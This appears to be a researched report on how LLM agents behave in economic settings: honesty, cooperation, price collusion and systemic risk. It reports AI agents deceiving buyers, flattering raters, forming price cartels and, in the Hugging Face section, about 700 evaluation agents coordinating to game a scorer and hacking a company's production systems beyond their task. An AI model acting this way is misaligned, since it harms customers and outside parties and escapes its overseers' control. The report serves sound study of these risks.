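Some current models seem to stay honest even when they have an incentive to deceive. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 almost never deceived customers in most of the eight kinds of service tested. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro did so much more widely. Developers can therefore build agents that seldom deceive, and customers who care can choose them. These results don't show whether that honesty would survive long competition.

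Selection for pleasing people also encourages sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear at the expense of the truth. Pilgrim and colleagues cite work by Mrinank Sharma and others in which training models for human approval produced sycophancy and reduced accuracy, another case of two traits changing together. Suppose a platform asks owners to rate their shopping agents before the parcel arrives. One variant reports that it found the best deal available, while another buys the same item but reports that it checked only three shops. If owners rate the first slightly higher and the platform promotes agents by rating, boastful agents will spread even though they shop no better.

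A trading agent also has to satisfy more than one party. Claudius, the agent that ran Anthropic's office shop, pleased customers by giving them discounts at its owners' expense. An owner who compared profits would select against this habit, while a platform that ranked shops by customer ratings would spread it. The Gemini sellers, by contrast, did exactly what their vendors asked and misled the buyers, so an agent that obeys its principal may still be dishonest with others.

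### When does honesty pay?

Honest and reliable agents do best where somebody checks the goods and a failed check costs the seller a lot. In the arithmetic market, with a fine of 500 units, an agent had to be right 80% of the time to break even. If the market had checked only half the answers, 60% would have been enough. If it had checked one in five, an agent that was always wrong would have broken even, because its average fine would have equalled its pay. A larger fine can make up for fewer checks, but only if the seller can't escape it by returning under a new name, which is easy for an agent that needs only a new wallet.

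Instructing merchant agents to be honest does not reliably make them honest. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) describes a test of six honesty instructions on merchant agents under pressure to win sales. The agents still made up product attributes in 43% to 93% of cases, compared with 82% to 99% without any such instruction. Only a warning that spelled out the penalty to the merchant's reputation helped much, and only with two of the models, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

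Tang and colleagues had more success with the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash. Adding one sentence that told sellers to claim only what their tools returned made the exaggeration mild. The improvement may be due to the newer model or to the gentler competition, since these sellers were not told to beat competitors. But vendors write their selling agents' instructions, and those who profit from exaggeration can leave the sentence out.

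Buyers can more easily change what they reward. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) describes a test in which a model chose among Amazon sellers of the same product. When its instructions stressed delivery time, it picked the faster seller 69.3% of the time, up from 53.9%. This works for delivery times because the buyer can compare them. An instruction to prefer honest sellers achieves little if the buyer's only evidence is what the sellers wrote about themselves.

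Tang and colleagues suggest that the store supply the missing evidence. It already monitors its tools as they run, so it could supplement the seller's description with the facts each tool has returned. That would have exposed the contact database at once. It would help less with goods whose quality is a matter of judgement, such as the three-cent summary of complaints about protein bars.

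## How could cooperation arise among agents that nobody coordinates?

Uncoordinated agents can come to cooperate if cheating today costs them more tomorrow. According to one optimistic hypothesis, they need only tasks, scarce resources and a way to talk, and trade, norms and shared records will follow. The hypothesis assumes five steps:

1. Computing is expensive, so developers build agents that use as little of it as possible.
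2. Many agents have overlapping tasks, and reusing another agent's result costs less than repeating the work.
3. The agents therefore look for each other and talk.
4. They trade results and computing power, and keep track of who delivers good work.
5. Their rules and records outlast the short-lived agents that made them, in a store that the agents maintain together.

Reusing results saves effort only if they are easy to check. An agent can quickly test whether a piece of code runs, but not whether a summary is fair. Messaging also uses computing power, so an agent that works alone may never start a conversation unless its developer gives it a reason to.

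The move from talking to trading is the weakest part of the argument. Sharing saves computing for the group, but an agent that takes other agents' results and offers none in return saves even more for itself. An agent that exists for ten minutes gains nothing from maintaining a library it will never consult again. Scarcity can also make agents compete. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) mentions AI crawlers, which download pages as training data, competing for the contents of small code-hosting sites and knocking some of them offline.

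Game theorists have studied several ways to make cooperation benefit the individual as well as the group. The main ones are repeated dealing, reputation and commitment.

### Repeated dealing

Suppose two agents swap research notes every day, and each can send real notes or made-up ones. If both are honest, each gains 3 cents. If only one cheats, it gains 5 cents and the other gains nothing. If both cheat, each gains 1 cent. In this prisoner's dilemma, an agent earns more from any single exchange by cheating, whatever the other agent does.

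Now suppose each agent is honest until the other cheats, and from then on always cheats. After each exchange, there is a probability δ of another one. An honest agent expects 3/(1 − δ) cents in total, while one that cheats immediately gets 5 cents and then 1 cent each time. Honesty pays if

$$\frac{3}{1-\delta} \ge 5 + \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}$$

which simplifies to δ ≥ ½. If the chance of another exchange is 80%, honesty earns 15 cents on average and cheating earns 9. If it is 20%, honesty earns 3.75 cents and cheating earns 5.25.

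Cooperation also requires that the agents not know when their trading will end. If both know that day 30 is the last, each will cheat on day 30, because no punishment can follow. They then have no future cooperation to protect on day 29, so they cheat that day too, and so on back to the first day.

Even when the future matters enough, cooperation is possible but not certain, because an agent can't do better by being honest with a partner that always cheats. If two agents will never meet again, δ is zero for that pair, however long each keeps trading with others. Repeated dealing can also sustain collusion, because two sellers that keep their prices high are in the same position as two honest traders.

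### Reputation

When two agents will never meet again, reputation lets third parties punish the one that refused to help. Vallinder and Hughes (2024) give the standard condition in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*. Suppose helping costs *c* and is worth *b* to the recipient, and agents know a partner's record with probability *q*. Helping only those who have helped others is then stable against free riders if *qb* > *c*. For example, suppose an agent can spend one cent to save another agent four. Refusing saves it one cent, but it loses four cents' worth of help if its next partner knows about the refusal. Helping is therefore more profitable if the chance that the next partner knows is above 25%.

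Under this rule, an agent that helps indiscriminately does just as well as one that checks records as long as everyone is helping, so indiscriminate helpers can spread until free riders can exploit them. To prevent this, agents have to treat refusing to help a cheat as good behaviour, so they need to know whom an agent refused. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) cites earlier work in which such rules could become unstable when agents had private, noisy information and disagreed about each other's records. Public registers for agents could supply a common record, but only if the ratings in them are genuine.

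Vallinder and Hughes tested whether language models would develop such rules themselves. Twelve copies of the same model started with 10 units each of a resource. In each of 12 rounds, they met in pairs that never repeated. One agent in each pair could give the other any amount, and the recipient received double. The donor saw how generous the recipient had been in its last turn as donor, how generous the agent it met in that turn had been before, and so on for up to three steps. The richer half then survived, and six new agents wrote their own strategies after reading the survivors'.

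Over ten generations, average wealth rose with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, didn't reliably rise with Gemini 1.5 Flash, and fell slightly with GPT-4o. Claude succeeded in only three of five runs. In those three, the first generation gave away 50% to 54% of its resources on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the two failures. This suggests that a small difference at the start can decide the outcome, though five runs are too few to establish a threshold.

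In another version, donors could pay to destroy part of a recipient's wealth. Claude agents did this in 0.06% of encounters and ended up richer than without the option, while Gemini agents did it in 14.29% and ended up poorer.

Generosity may have grown because strategies changed during copying, an effect the Price equation separates from selection. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. Pilgrim and colleagues point out that the experiment can't separate this bias from selection.

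The ranking of the developers also changed. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative of four models.

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) replaced the automatic record with gossip. After each decision, the recipient posted a public message about the donor, which could be false. The agents were instructed to maximise their own long-term gain. The four reasoning models never helped anyone without gossip, but helped in 69% to 100% of cases once it was added. When the game had a known last round, they mostly refused despite the gossip, as the theory predicts.

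These results suggest a different reading of a 2025 experiment, cited in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), in which reasoning models free-rode more than other models and avoided paying to punish. Zhu and colleagues argue that reasoning models are more sensitive to incentives rather than inherently less cooperative. That explanation is reassuring only where someone has set incentives that favour cooperation.

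Gossip also withstood some abuse. Zhu and colleagues added two attackers that praised each other, slandered everyone else and never helped. With most models, the ordinary agents still did better than the attackers, because they compared the gossip with their own experience.

### Cheap new names

These defences work only if agents can recognise a cheat. A cheat that opens a new wallet has no record, and its old partners can't punish it. If strangers trust newcomers, the cheat can earn 5 cents from every exchange of notes, while honest agents earn 3.

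In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001), Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick found that a group whose members can replace their names for free can still cooperate a great deal if newcomers have to accept poor treatment until they build up a good record. Honest newcomers suffer too, but Friedman and Resnick proved that, under their assumptions, no other arrangement sustains much more cooperation.

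A market can instead charge for new names. In the note-swapping example, cheating an honest partner earns an extra 2 cents today. If the chance of another exchange is 80%, the cheat has an 80% chance of needing a new name, so a fee above 2.5 cents removes the profit. Honest newcomers have to pay it too. The fee must also grow with the amount a cheat can steal, because one that protects three-cent purchases won't deter cheating on a $300 purchase.

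Language models may make the problem worse by cooperating too readily with strangers. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in games where partners changed every round. The models cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no history. Against partners that had just defected, they defected 80% to 100% of the time. An agent that cheats and then changes its name might therefore be treated better than an honest agent that keeps its name. However, no agent has a history at the start of a game, so the models may have cooperated more simply because the game was beginning.

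### Commitment

Two agents that can commit in advance to how they will act can cooperate even if they will never meet again and have no record of past behavior. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced *program equilibrium*, in which each principal submits a program that can read the other's program before it acts. Suppose both submit this one: "If the other program is identical to this one, be honest. Otherwise, cheat." Both programs are then honest, and each principal gains 3 cents. If one principal switches to a different program, the other's program cheats and the principal that switched gains at most 1 cent, so neither has a reason to switch.

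In this simple version, a single extra space in one program would destroy cooperation. A bigger problem for web agents is that nobody can read a language model's weights and reliably predict what it will do. The agents that Willis and colleagues studied avoid this problem because a model writes a strategy in plain language and then turns it into a short program that people can read and test before use. But the other side still needs proof that the program it read is the one running.

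Agents can also sign a contract that changes the payoffs. Suppose an agent that cheats an honest partner has to pay that partner 3 cents. Cheating an honest partner then earns 5 − 3 = 2 cents, less than the 3 cents for honesty. If the partner cheats, an honest agent receives 3 cents in compensation, while cheating back earns only 1. Honesty is then the better choice whatever the partner does, provided somebody can establish who cheated and collect the money.

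Tewolde and colleagues compared contracts with other mechanisms in four games, including a prisoner's dilemma. They told the models playing the games to maximise their own points. Under the repetition and reputation mechanisms, each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another. Under mediation, players could let a third party with publicly known rules choose for them. The models proposed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on them.

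The table shows how much of the gain from full cooperation the models achieved. For the last column, Tewolde and colleagues simulated users switching to whichever models earned more.

| Mechanism | All six models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 32% | Not tested |
| Reputation, including partners' partners | 23% | Not tested |
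| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | Over 99% |

In the simulation, selection eliminated most of the little cooperation there was when no mechanism supported it. With repetition, mediation or contracts, selection increased cooperation, because models that defected too often lost users. Competition can therefore favour cooperative agents, but the simulation only changed how common six existing models were, so it couldn't produce new ways to cheat. It also enforced every contract perfectly and for free.

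Reputation worked much less well here than in the study by Zhu and colleagues, whose agents could explain their judgements in words and put far more weight on the future. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the messages with a 1 or 0 and didn't tell the agents which was good, cooperation fell sharply.

### Sharing a resource

Two trading partners can punish each other by refusing to deal. Punishing this way is harder when many agents share a resource, such as an online service that slows down for everyone when some agents send too many requests.

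*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes GovSim, a simulation in which five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches in private, find out what everyone took and talk about it. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons, so the agents can take 50 tons a month, or 10 tons each, indefinitely. Two other versions, with a pasture and a polluted river, use the same arithmetic.

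Most of the models tested never sustained the resource for all 12 months, and the smaller ones often destroyed it in the first month. The best, GPT-4o, succeeded in 53% of runs. When a newcomer that cared only about its own profit joined a group of four GPT-4o agents, the success rate fell to 33%. Communication reduced overuse by 21%.

Agents also did better when prompted to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did. Piatti and colleagues present this as a form of moral reasoning. But the prompt, as given in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), also includes the most each agent can take without shrinking the stock. It may have helped because the agents didn't have to calculate that limit themselves.

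Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, tested newer models on a similar lake and let some groups make laws, which agents wrote as short programs and passed by majority vote. Each agent needed seven units of fish per round to survive. When there was plenty of fish for everyone, groups that could make laws got through all 12 rounds without anyone starving in 75% of runs, compared with 52.5% for groups that couldn't. This difference was not statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

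When the lake could sustainably supply only 28 units a round and the agents needed 35, the success rate was 2.5% with laws and 0% without them. This counts against the hypothesis that scarcity produces cooperation, although expensive computing is a milder scarcity than a lake that can't feed everyone. Starting with a common reserve of 100 units raised the success rate to 27.5%, mostly because the agents voted to share it out.

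The agents could also have saved the group by removing a member. They often proposed laws to do so but seldom passed them, and their votes depended heavily on how the proposal was presented. In a controlled test, the same removal passed 8% of the time when the ballot named the victim and 55% when the removal would happen later. One sentence of framing could raise agents' approval of their own removal from 2.5% to 91%. A norm this sensitive to framing is not a stable trait of the model, and whoever writes the agents' prompts has a lot of control over it.

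Cooperation is harder still in large groups. In one game that Willis and colleagues used, all players receive an equal share of twice the total contributed. An agent that contributes one unit gets back half a unit from that contribution in a group of four, but only about 0.03 units in a group of 64. The agents couldn't talk, and they saw only how many others had cooperated. Willis and colleagues simulated 512 users who each chose a model and a selfish or collective attitude, and who tended to copy the choices of more successful users. In the larger groups, selfish agents took over and everyone ended up worse off.

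Han and colleagues cite mathematical models in which a small fraction of agents that always cooperate is enough to stabilise cooperation among people, although the benefit depends on how strongly selection acts.

### Moltbook

Moltbook, a Reddit-like forum only for AI agents, appeared to show agents building a society outside the laboratory. It opened on 28 January 2026, and over 150,000 agents registered within three days. Agents founded a religion called Crustafarianism, declared humanity obsolete and seemed to be inventing a private language. Meta bought the platform in March, according to a Reuters report cited in *Form Without Function* (2026).

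People were behind much of this activity. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, reports that the security company Wiz found an unprotected database in which 1.5 million claimed agents belonged to about 17,000 human accounts, an average of 88 each. Creating a new name therefore took very little effort. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) notes that linking an agent to a human operator was optional.

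Li tried to separate agents acting on their own from those steered by people. OpenClaw, the software behind Moltbook's agents, wakes an agent at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, so irregular posting suggests that a person is prompting it. Among the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% looked autonomous, 54.8% looked human-influenced and the rest were unclear. None of the six viral phenomena that Li traced, including the religion and the manifestos, began with a clearly autonomous agent.

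Irregular posting is only indirect evidence of human involvement, since an unreliable server can also cause it. Li found no link between irregular timing and signs of human involvement in the posts' content, such as promotional language. Accounts that posted irregularly were the first to return after a 44-hour shutdown, which offers some support for timing as evidence. But operators had to reconnect their agents by hand, so the order of return may only show which owners were paying attention.

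Li reports that the autonomous agents returned each other's attention at a rate 23 times lower than people do on social networks, so repeated dealing had little chance to produce cooperation. Across the forum, 93.8% of comments replied to a post rather than to another comment. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) leaves open whether this is a thin imitation of human conversation or a different kind of social behaviour.

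*MoltNet* (2026), which followed 148,000 agents for a month, offers the best evidence that norms did form. Agents responded strongly to social rewards, adopted the norms of particular communities and enforced them on others. Some of these norms may have come from the agents' operators, and following them required little more than writing a post. Moltbook is therefore a poor test of whether agents would share something scarce.

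Enforcement by people had a more obvious effect. According to Li, four accounts wrote about 32% of all comments before the platform intervened and 0.5% afterwards.

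## When does cooperation among agents harm everyone else?

Cooperation among agents is *collusion* when they gain by harming people outside the arrangement, who can be customers, the agents' own principals or the public. The conditions that help agents trade honestly, such as repeated dealing, visible records and a way to talk, also help sellers keep prices high. A seller that refuses to undercut its competitor is cooperating reliably with that competitor, but their customers pay higher prices.

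### Two sellers

Suppose two agents sell similar drinks that cost them $1 a bottle. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, use a demand formula in which the first seller's sales per round depend on both prices, *p*₁ and *p*₂:

$$q_1 = 100 \times \frac{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25}}{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25} + e^{(2-p_2)/0.25} + 1}$$

The 1 in the denominator stands for people who buy nothing. A seller that cuts its price wins over some of these people and some of its competitor's customers. The formula gives these results:

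| Prices | Bottles sold | Profit per round |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge $1.47 | 47 each | $22 each |
| Both charge $1.92 | 37 each | $34 each |
| One cuts to $1.66, the other stays at $1.92 | 62 and 22 | $41 and $20 |

The competitive price is $1.47, because at that price neither seller can earn more by changing its price alone. A monopolist that owned both sellers would charge $1.92. If both charge $1.92, a seller gains most from a one-time cut by dropping to $1.66, which earns it an extra $7. But if the other seller responds by going back to $1.47 for good, the one that cut its price earns $12 less in every later round than if both had kept charging $1.92. As with the agents that swapped research notes, the arrangement can last if the chance of another round is high enough, here about 40% or more.

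Collusion raises the price of a bottle by 31%, and customers buy 73 bottles instead of 94. By economists' usual measure of what buyers gain from a purchase, customers lose about $39 a round, while the sellers together gain $23. The other $16 is lost because some sales no longer happen.

### Sellers that cannot talk

In 2020 the economist Emilio Calvano and his colleagues showed that fairly simple programs can learn to charge such prices. Their sellers used Q-learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which action pays best in each situation. Fish and colleagues explain that, given enough time, the programs learned to punish a price cut by cutting their own prices, then raising them again over several rounds. Sceptics doubted that this mattered in practice, because the programs needed long and costly training and competitors could easily exploit them.

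Language models need no such training. Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with two GPT-4 agents, which set prices for 300 rounds. The agents' instructions made long-run profit the top priority and didn't mention cooperating, punishing price cuts or avoiding price wars. The agents couldn't communicate and weren't told that their competitor was also a program. Each saw both sellers' past prices and its own sales, and could leave notes for itself.

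The researchers tested two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs each, and both led to prices above the competitive level. With the version that told the agents not to do anything that would undermine profitability, total profits came close to a monopolist's, and some prices exceeded the monopoly price ($1.92 in the drinks example). Prices were substantially lower with the other version, which mentioned that a lower price usually sells more.

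High prices alone don't prove collusion, since an agent could overcharge because it sets prices badly. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) points out that collusion depends on how agents would react to a price cut, which a record of steady prices can't show.

Fish and colleagues looked for such reactions and found that, on average, an agent lowered its price after its competitor did, raised it after its competitor did, and kept this up for several rounds. When they went back to earlier points in the runs and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence advising it to avoid a price war, the agent charged substantially more. This is good evidence that trying to avoid a price war can keep prices high, but it is probably not the whole explanation. Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned a price war, although 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to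 starting one.

The results also held for GPT-5.2, a much more capable model, and for sellers with unequal demand.

Sellers can also avoid competing by focusing on different products. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents that decided how much of several products to supply divided the market this way. Customers could then face a near-monopoly for each product, even though the sellers had never matched prices.

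### Sellers that can talk

In Vending-Bench Arena, the competitive version of Andon Labs' simulation, several agents run vending machines at the same location. Each tries to finish with as much money as possible, and they can email, trade with and pay each other. According to Futurism, Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel with its competitors, and the price of bottled water rose to $3.

In a July 2026 round, GPT-5.6 Sol competed against Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3. According to Reece (2026), summarising a TechCrunch article, all three were buying drinks for $1.50 a bottle when Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, 43% above cost. The others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14. The agents readily proposed a cartel but had no way to enforce it. Customers gained little when Sol broke the agreement, since a one-cent cut can attract most of the buyers without making the drinks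 noticeably cheaper.

Sol finished first with about $7,400, followed by Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200, according to TechFeed. The agents knew that their competitors were AI systems, but human pseudonyms hid each model's identity. Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* claims that Opus 5 broke 11 price agreements, far more than the others. That article is not very reliable, because it also reports that Opus 5 won with $11,182, which was its average score when it ran a machine alone.

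Models differ in how readily they collude. Andon Labs reports that when Claude Fable 5 competed with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, only Fable 5 initiated price collusion. In the company's other business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

Cartels also formed in a simulated auction where agents could message each other. *Emergent Price Fixing by LLM Auction Agents* reports that all the models tested agreed on price floors and enforced them over eight rounds, although nothing in their instructions suggested it.

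### Prompts and simple markets

These experiments may exaggerate the danger, because most real markets have more sellers and the sellers are less alike. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), increasing the number of agents from two to five prevented coordination for as long as the experiment lasted. The drinks example suggests that this is because cheating is much more tempting with five sellers. With two, the best price cut raises the cheat's profit for one round by about a fifth. With five, by the same formula, a seller that undercuts the rest can double its profit for the round, from $17 at the collusive price to $34.

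Coordination also broke down when one agent gave less weight to future profits than the other, and when a language model competed with a Q-learning program. But Fish and colleagues found that prices stayed high when firms used different kinds of pricing agents, so a mix of agents does not reliably prevent high prices.

The agents' sensitivity to wording is also limited reassurance, because an ordinary instruction such as "Maximise long-run profit" can lead to high prices without anyone writing "collude". In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026), agents with unoptimised prompts kept changing their prices and colluded only on average. After an automated process optimised the prompts, prices became stable, and the agents also colluded in new markets with different demand. The optimised prompts contained rules such as keeping a steady discount to the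 competitor's price and avoiding ties. A firm that keeps whichever prompt earns the most could end up with similar rules and might not find them suspicious.

Evidence from real markets is less direct. Fish and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Adams and colleagues, which found that markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing. These firms may have colluded, but they may also have become better at judging what each customer would pay. Several airlines, including Delta and Virgin Atlantic, have recently adopted pricing tools based on generative AI, as has Xianyu, Alibaba's second-hand marketplace. Collusion is most plausible where two or three sellers using such tools compete every day and can see each other's prices, for example on a route that only two airlines fly.

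### Why competition law fits poorly

Competition law mostly targets agreements. If the owners of two petrol stations agree on a price by phone, they break the law in most countries, but they usually don't if each just watches the other's sign and decides not to undercut it. This distinction works reasonably well for people, who often have to talk to keep a cartel going and leave evidence when they do.

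The GPT-4 agents kept prices high without exchanging anything except prices. A prosecutor would find no agreement between the agents and no wish to collude among the firms, which had asked their agents only for profit. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites extensive legal and policy work on how algorithms blur the boundary between firms that agree and firms that merely behave alike.

The law applies more clearly to the emails in Vending-Bench Arena. If a sales manager had sent Sol's proposal, it would be a written offer to fix prices. But applying the law is still difficult because the firms' managers may know nothing about the proposal.

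Parties that don't compete with each other can also harm customers. *Institutional AI* describes work by Affonso (2026) on "vertical tacit collusion", in which a platform and its sellers independently learn strategies that together exploit the biases of AI shoppers. For example, a platform might learn to show the most profitable offer first, while sellers learn that the first offer sells even at a high price. Shoppers would then pay more without any agreement between the platform and the sellers.

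A ban on instructing agents to collude would miss most of this behaviour. Fish and colleagues changed prices substantially by altering a few harmless-looking lines in the agents' instructions, and a regulator could hardly list every phrase that has this effect. Testing the agent's behaviour is more promising, because an investigator can show a copy of the agent a competitor's price cut and see how it responds, which is impossible with a human manager. The result may still be ambiguous, since firms in healthy competition also match price cuts.

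American officials have started to address the problem. In a 2026 speech quoted by Fish and colleagues, Daniel Glad, a senior official for criminal antitrust enforcement at the US Department of Justice, said that a company can't claim to take compliance seriously if nobody there understands its pricing technology. "'The model did it' is not compliance," he said. The warning leaves open what a firm should do if it understands its agent and finds that the agent keeps prices high without any agreement.

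Some legal advice makes such behaviour harder to study. In 2023 the law firm Winston & Strawn advised companies not to publicly disclose information about their pricing algorithms, because regulators might treat the disclosure as communication with competitors. The advice is sensible for each company, but it leaves customers and researchers with little evidence except the prices.

### The attack on Hugging Face

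Agents can also cooperate against outsiders when they have nothing to sell. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack software. Each agent had to use a particular flaw in a target program to retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof of success. The agents were supposed to work in isolation. Many had impossible tasks, and OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that no model has ever solved 198 of the 898.

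On 8 July an agent with an impossible task posted a request for help in the agents' shared store of software packages. Others found the message and replied. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood Research, reports that over 50 agents were using the message board within hours. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Impossible tasks were clearly a large part of the cause, since 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among the 198 impossible ones.

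The agents mainly worked on getting the automatic scorer to pass them. The agent that had started the board gave its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget, and the newcomer sent out hundreds of assignments. Agents wrote HOLD to reserve shared equipment and VETO to block a plan. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages cryptographically to guard against false names, which are also a problem in agent markets. The agents didn't always coordinate well. One gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky proposal, heard nothing and went ahead.

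To get results that would help the rest, some agents ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks. Others pressured reluctant volunteers. One agent told another that its score was already lost and that its sacrifice would "save hundreds".

On 11 July about 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on its production systems and downloaded four private code repositories. Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. At least one refused to take part.

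METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. In a sample of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, and about 60 had this as their main motive. About 30 mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts. OpenAI puts more emphasis on the search for solutions. The two accounts overlap because a record of an earlier attempt could reveal both a solution and how the scorer worked.

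These figures are rough because AI agents did the classification and METR didn't have time to check it carefully. The classifying agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also powered about 5% of the agents involved in the attack. OpenAI agreed the investigation's questions with METR but set the dates itself and could remove non-public information from the report. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free computing for the analysis.

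The attack was also unnecessary. The agents had worked out within hours how to produce the flags, but they believed the scorer would read the record of their work and reject a flag obtained that way. According to METR, OpenAI had not set up any such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had.

Repeated dealing and reputation explain little of this cooperation. Agents rarely traded favours explicitly, and METR didn't notice any free-riding. Training is a more likely explanation. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of a single research model, and OpenAI had taught its models to work together through an official collaboration tool. In rare cases during training, agents also improvised their own channels, and training reinforced this. Nobody planned the attack in advance, but the agents already had a habit of helping each other.

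OpenAI calls the incident an outlier and attributes it to impossible tasks, very long runs and messages from other agents. It also reports that a model's tendency to break into infrastructure can fall more than 100-fold when the model runs with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. OpenAI made this measurement itself, and people who run web agents may use quite different software. Their agents will also meet impossible tasks, such as booking a room in a full hotel.

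## How could an agent economy fail the people it is meant to serve?

Agents can harm people without colluding or attacking anyone. On 6 May 2010, trading programs that were doing what their owners had asked helped bring down American share prices within minutes. An agent economy could fail that suddenly, but it could also cost people a few dollars in each bargain or serve them less and less over many years.

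### The flash crash

Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017), in *The Flash Crash*, studied that afternoon using records of every trade in the E-mini, a contract whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. Each contract was worth about $50,000. The official report that they quote gives this sequence:

1. At 2:32 p.m., in an already nervous market, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it held.
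2. It left the selling to a program, which aimed to make up 9% of the trading volume of the previous minute, whatever the price.
3. High-frequency traders and other buyers took the contracts at first. Some of them sold shares at the same time, which passed the pressure on to the stock market.
4. By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. Buyers' remaining orders covered fewer than 1,050, less than 1% of the figure at the start of the day.
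5. The exchange's software paused trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then recovered.
6. Many individual shares were still falling. Between 2:40 and 3:00, over 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% away from those of 2:40. By 3:08 most prices were back to normal.

The 9% rule can fail to stop one seller from swamping the market because it counts all trading, including contracts that fast traders buy and quickly resell to each other. If the market trades 30,000 contracts in a minute, the program sells 2,700 in the next. If reselling doubles the volume, the program sells 5,400, even though nobody new wants to buy.

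The fast traders could not absorb that much. The 16 high-frequency accounts that Kirilenko and colleagues identified never held more than about 4,000 contracts between them. They traded during the crash much as they had on the previous three days. Shortly before the pause they sold about 2,000 contracts, and prices fell further. In a 2014 version of the paper, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that the fast traders didn't cause the crash but contributed to it by trading ahead of slower participants. Speed is therefore only part of the explanation, since there were too few buyers for such a large sale and the speed left no time to find more.

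A five-second pause was enough to stop the fall in the E-mini, which trades on a single exchange that can halt everyone at once. Web agents buy from many separate sellers, and no operator can pause them all, so circuit breakers are harder to build. A recovery in prices also doesn't help someone whose agent has already sold at the bottom.

### A hundred copies of one judgement

A sudden failure is more likely if many agents run on the same model and therefore make the same mistakes. If 100 agents each estimate the value of a used car with a typical error of $1,000, and their errors are unrelated, high and low guesses mostly cancel out and the average is typically off by only $100. But if all 100 misread the same patch of rust in a photograph, the average is off by as much as a single guess.

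Most cases lie between these extremes. If *n* agents are equally accurate and ρ is the correlation between any two agents' errors (0 if unrelated, 1 if identical), the group is worth this many independent agents:

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

At a correlation of 0.5, the average of the 100 agents is about as accurate as the average of two independent ones, and is typically off by $711. Adding another 900 agents only reduces this error to $707. Even at a correlation of 0.2, the average of 100 agents is less accurate than that of five independent ones.

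Shared errors also make agents act at the same moment. Suppose each of 100 agents has a 1% chance of mistaking a brief outage at a travel site for a bankruptcy and cancelling its owner's bookings. If the agents err independently, one cancels on average, and the chance that ten or more do is less than one in ten million. If they all err together, there is a 1% chance that all 100 cancel. The average number of cancellations is the same, but a site that can easily refund one customer may go bankrupt if it has to refund all 100 at once. In a permeable economy, people without agents would lose their bookings too.

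Copies of a model don't always agree, because they have different instructions and read different pages. Operators can also mix models from several developers, but this helps only to the extent that the models' errors differ, and they may share errors because they all learned from much the same web.

Agents can also lose their independence by talking to each other. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) simulated 15 kinds of group failure in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*. When agents discussed a question over several rounds, the majority view tended to prevail even if the moderator agent had initially opposed it. When one agent appeared to have authority, the others dropped plans that met the required standards and followed its opinion.

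Huang and colleagues report that such failures occurred often. But they built each simulation to look for a particular failure, so the frequencies are weak evidence of how common the failures would be in real markets. *Agentic Microphysics* (2026) calls validation the central methodological problem for such simulations.

### Subcontractors and messages

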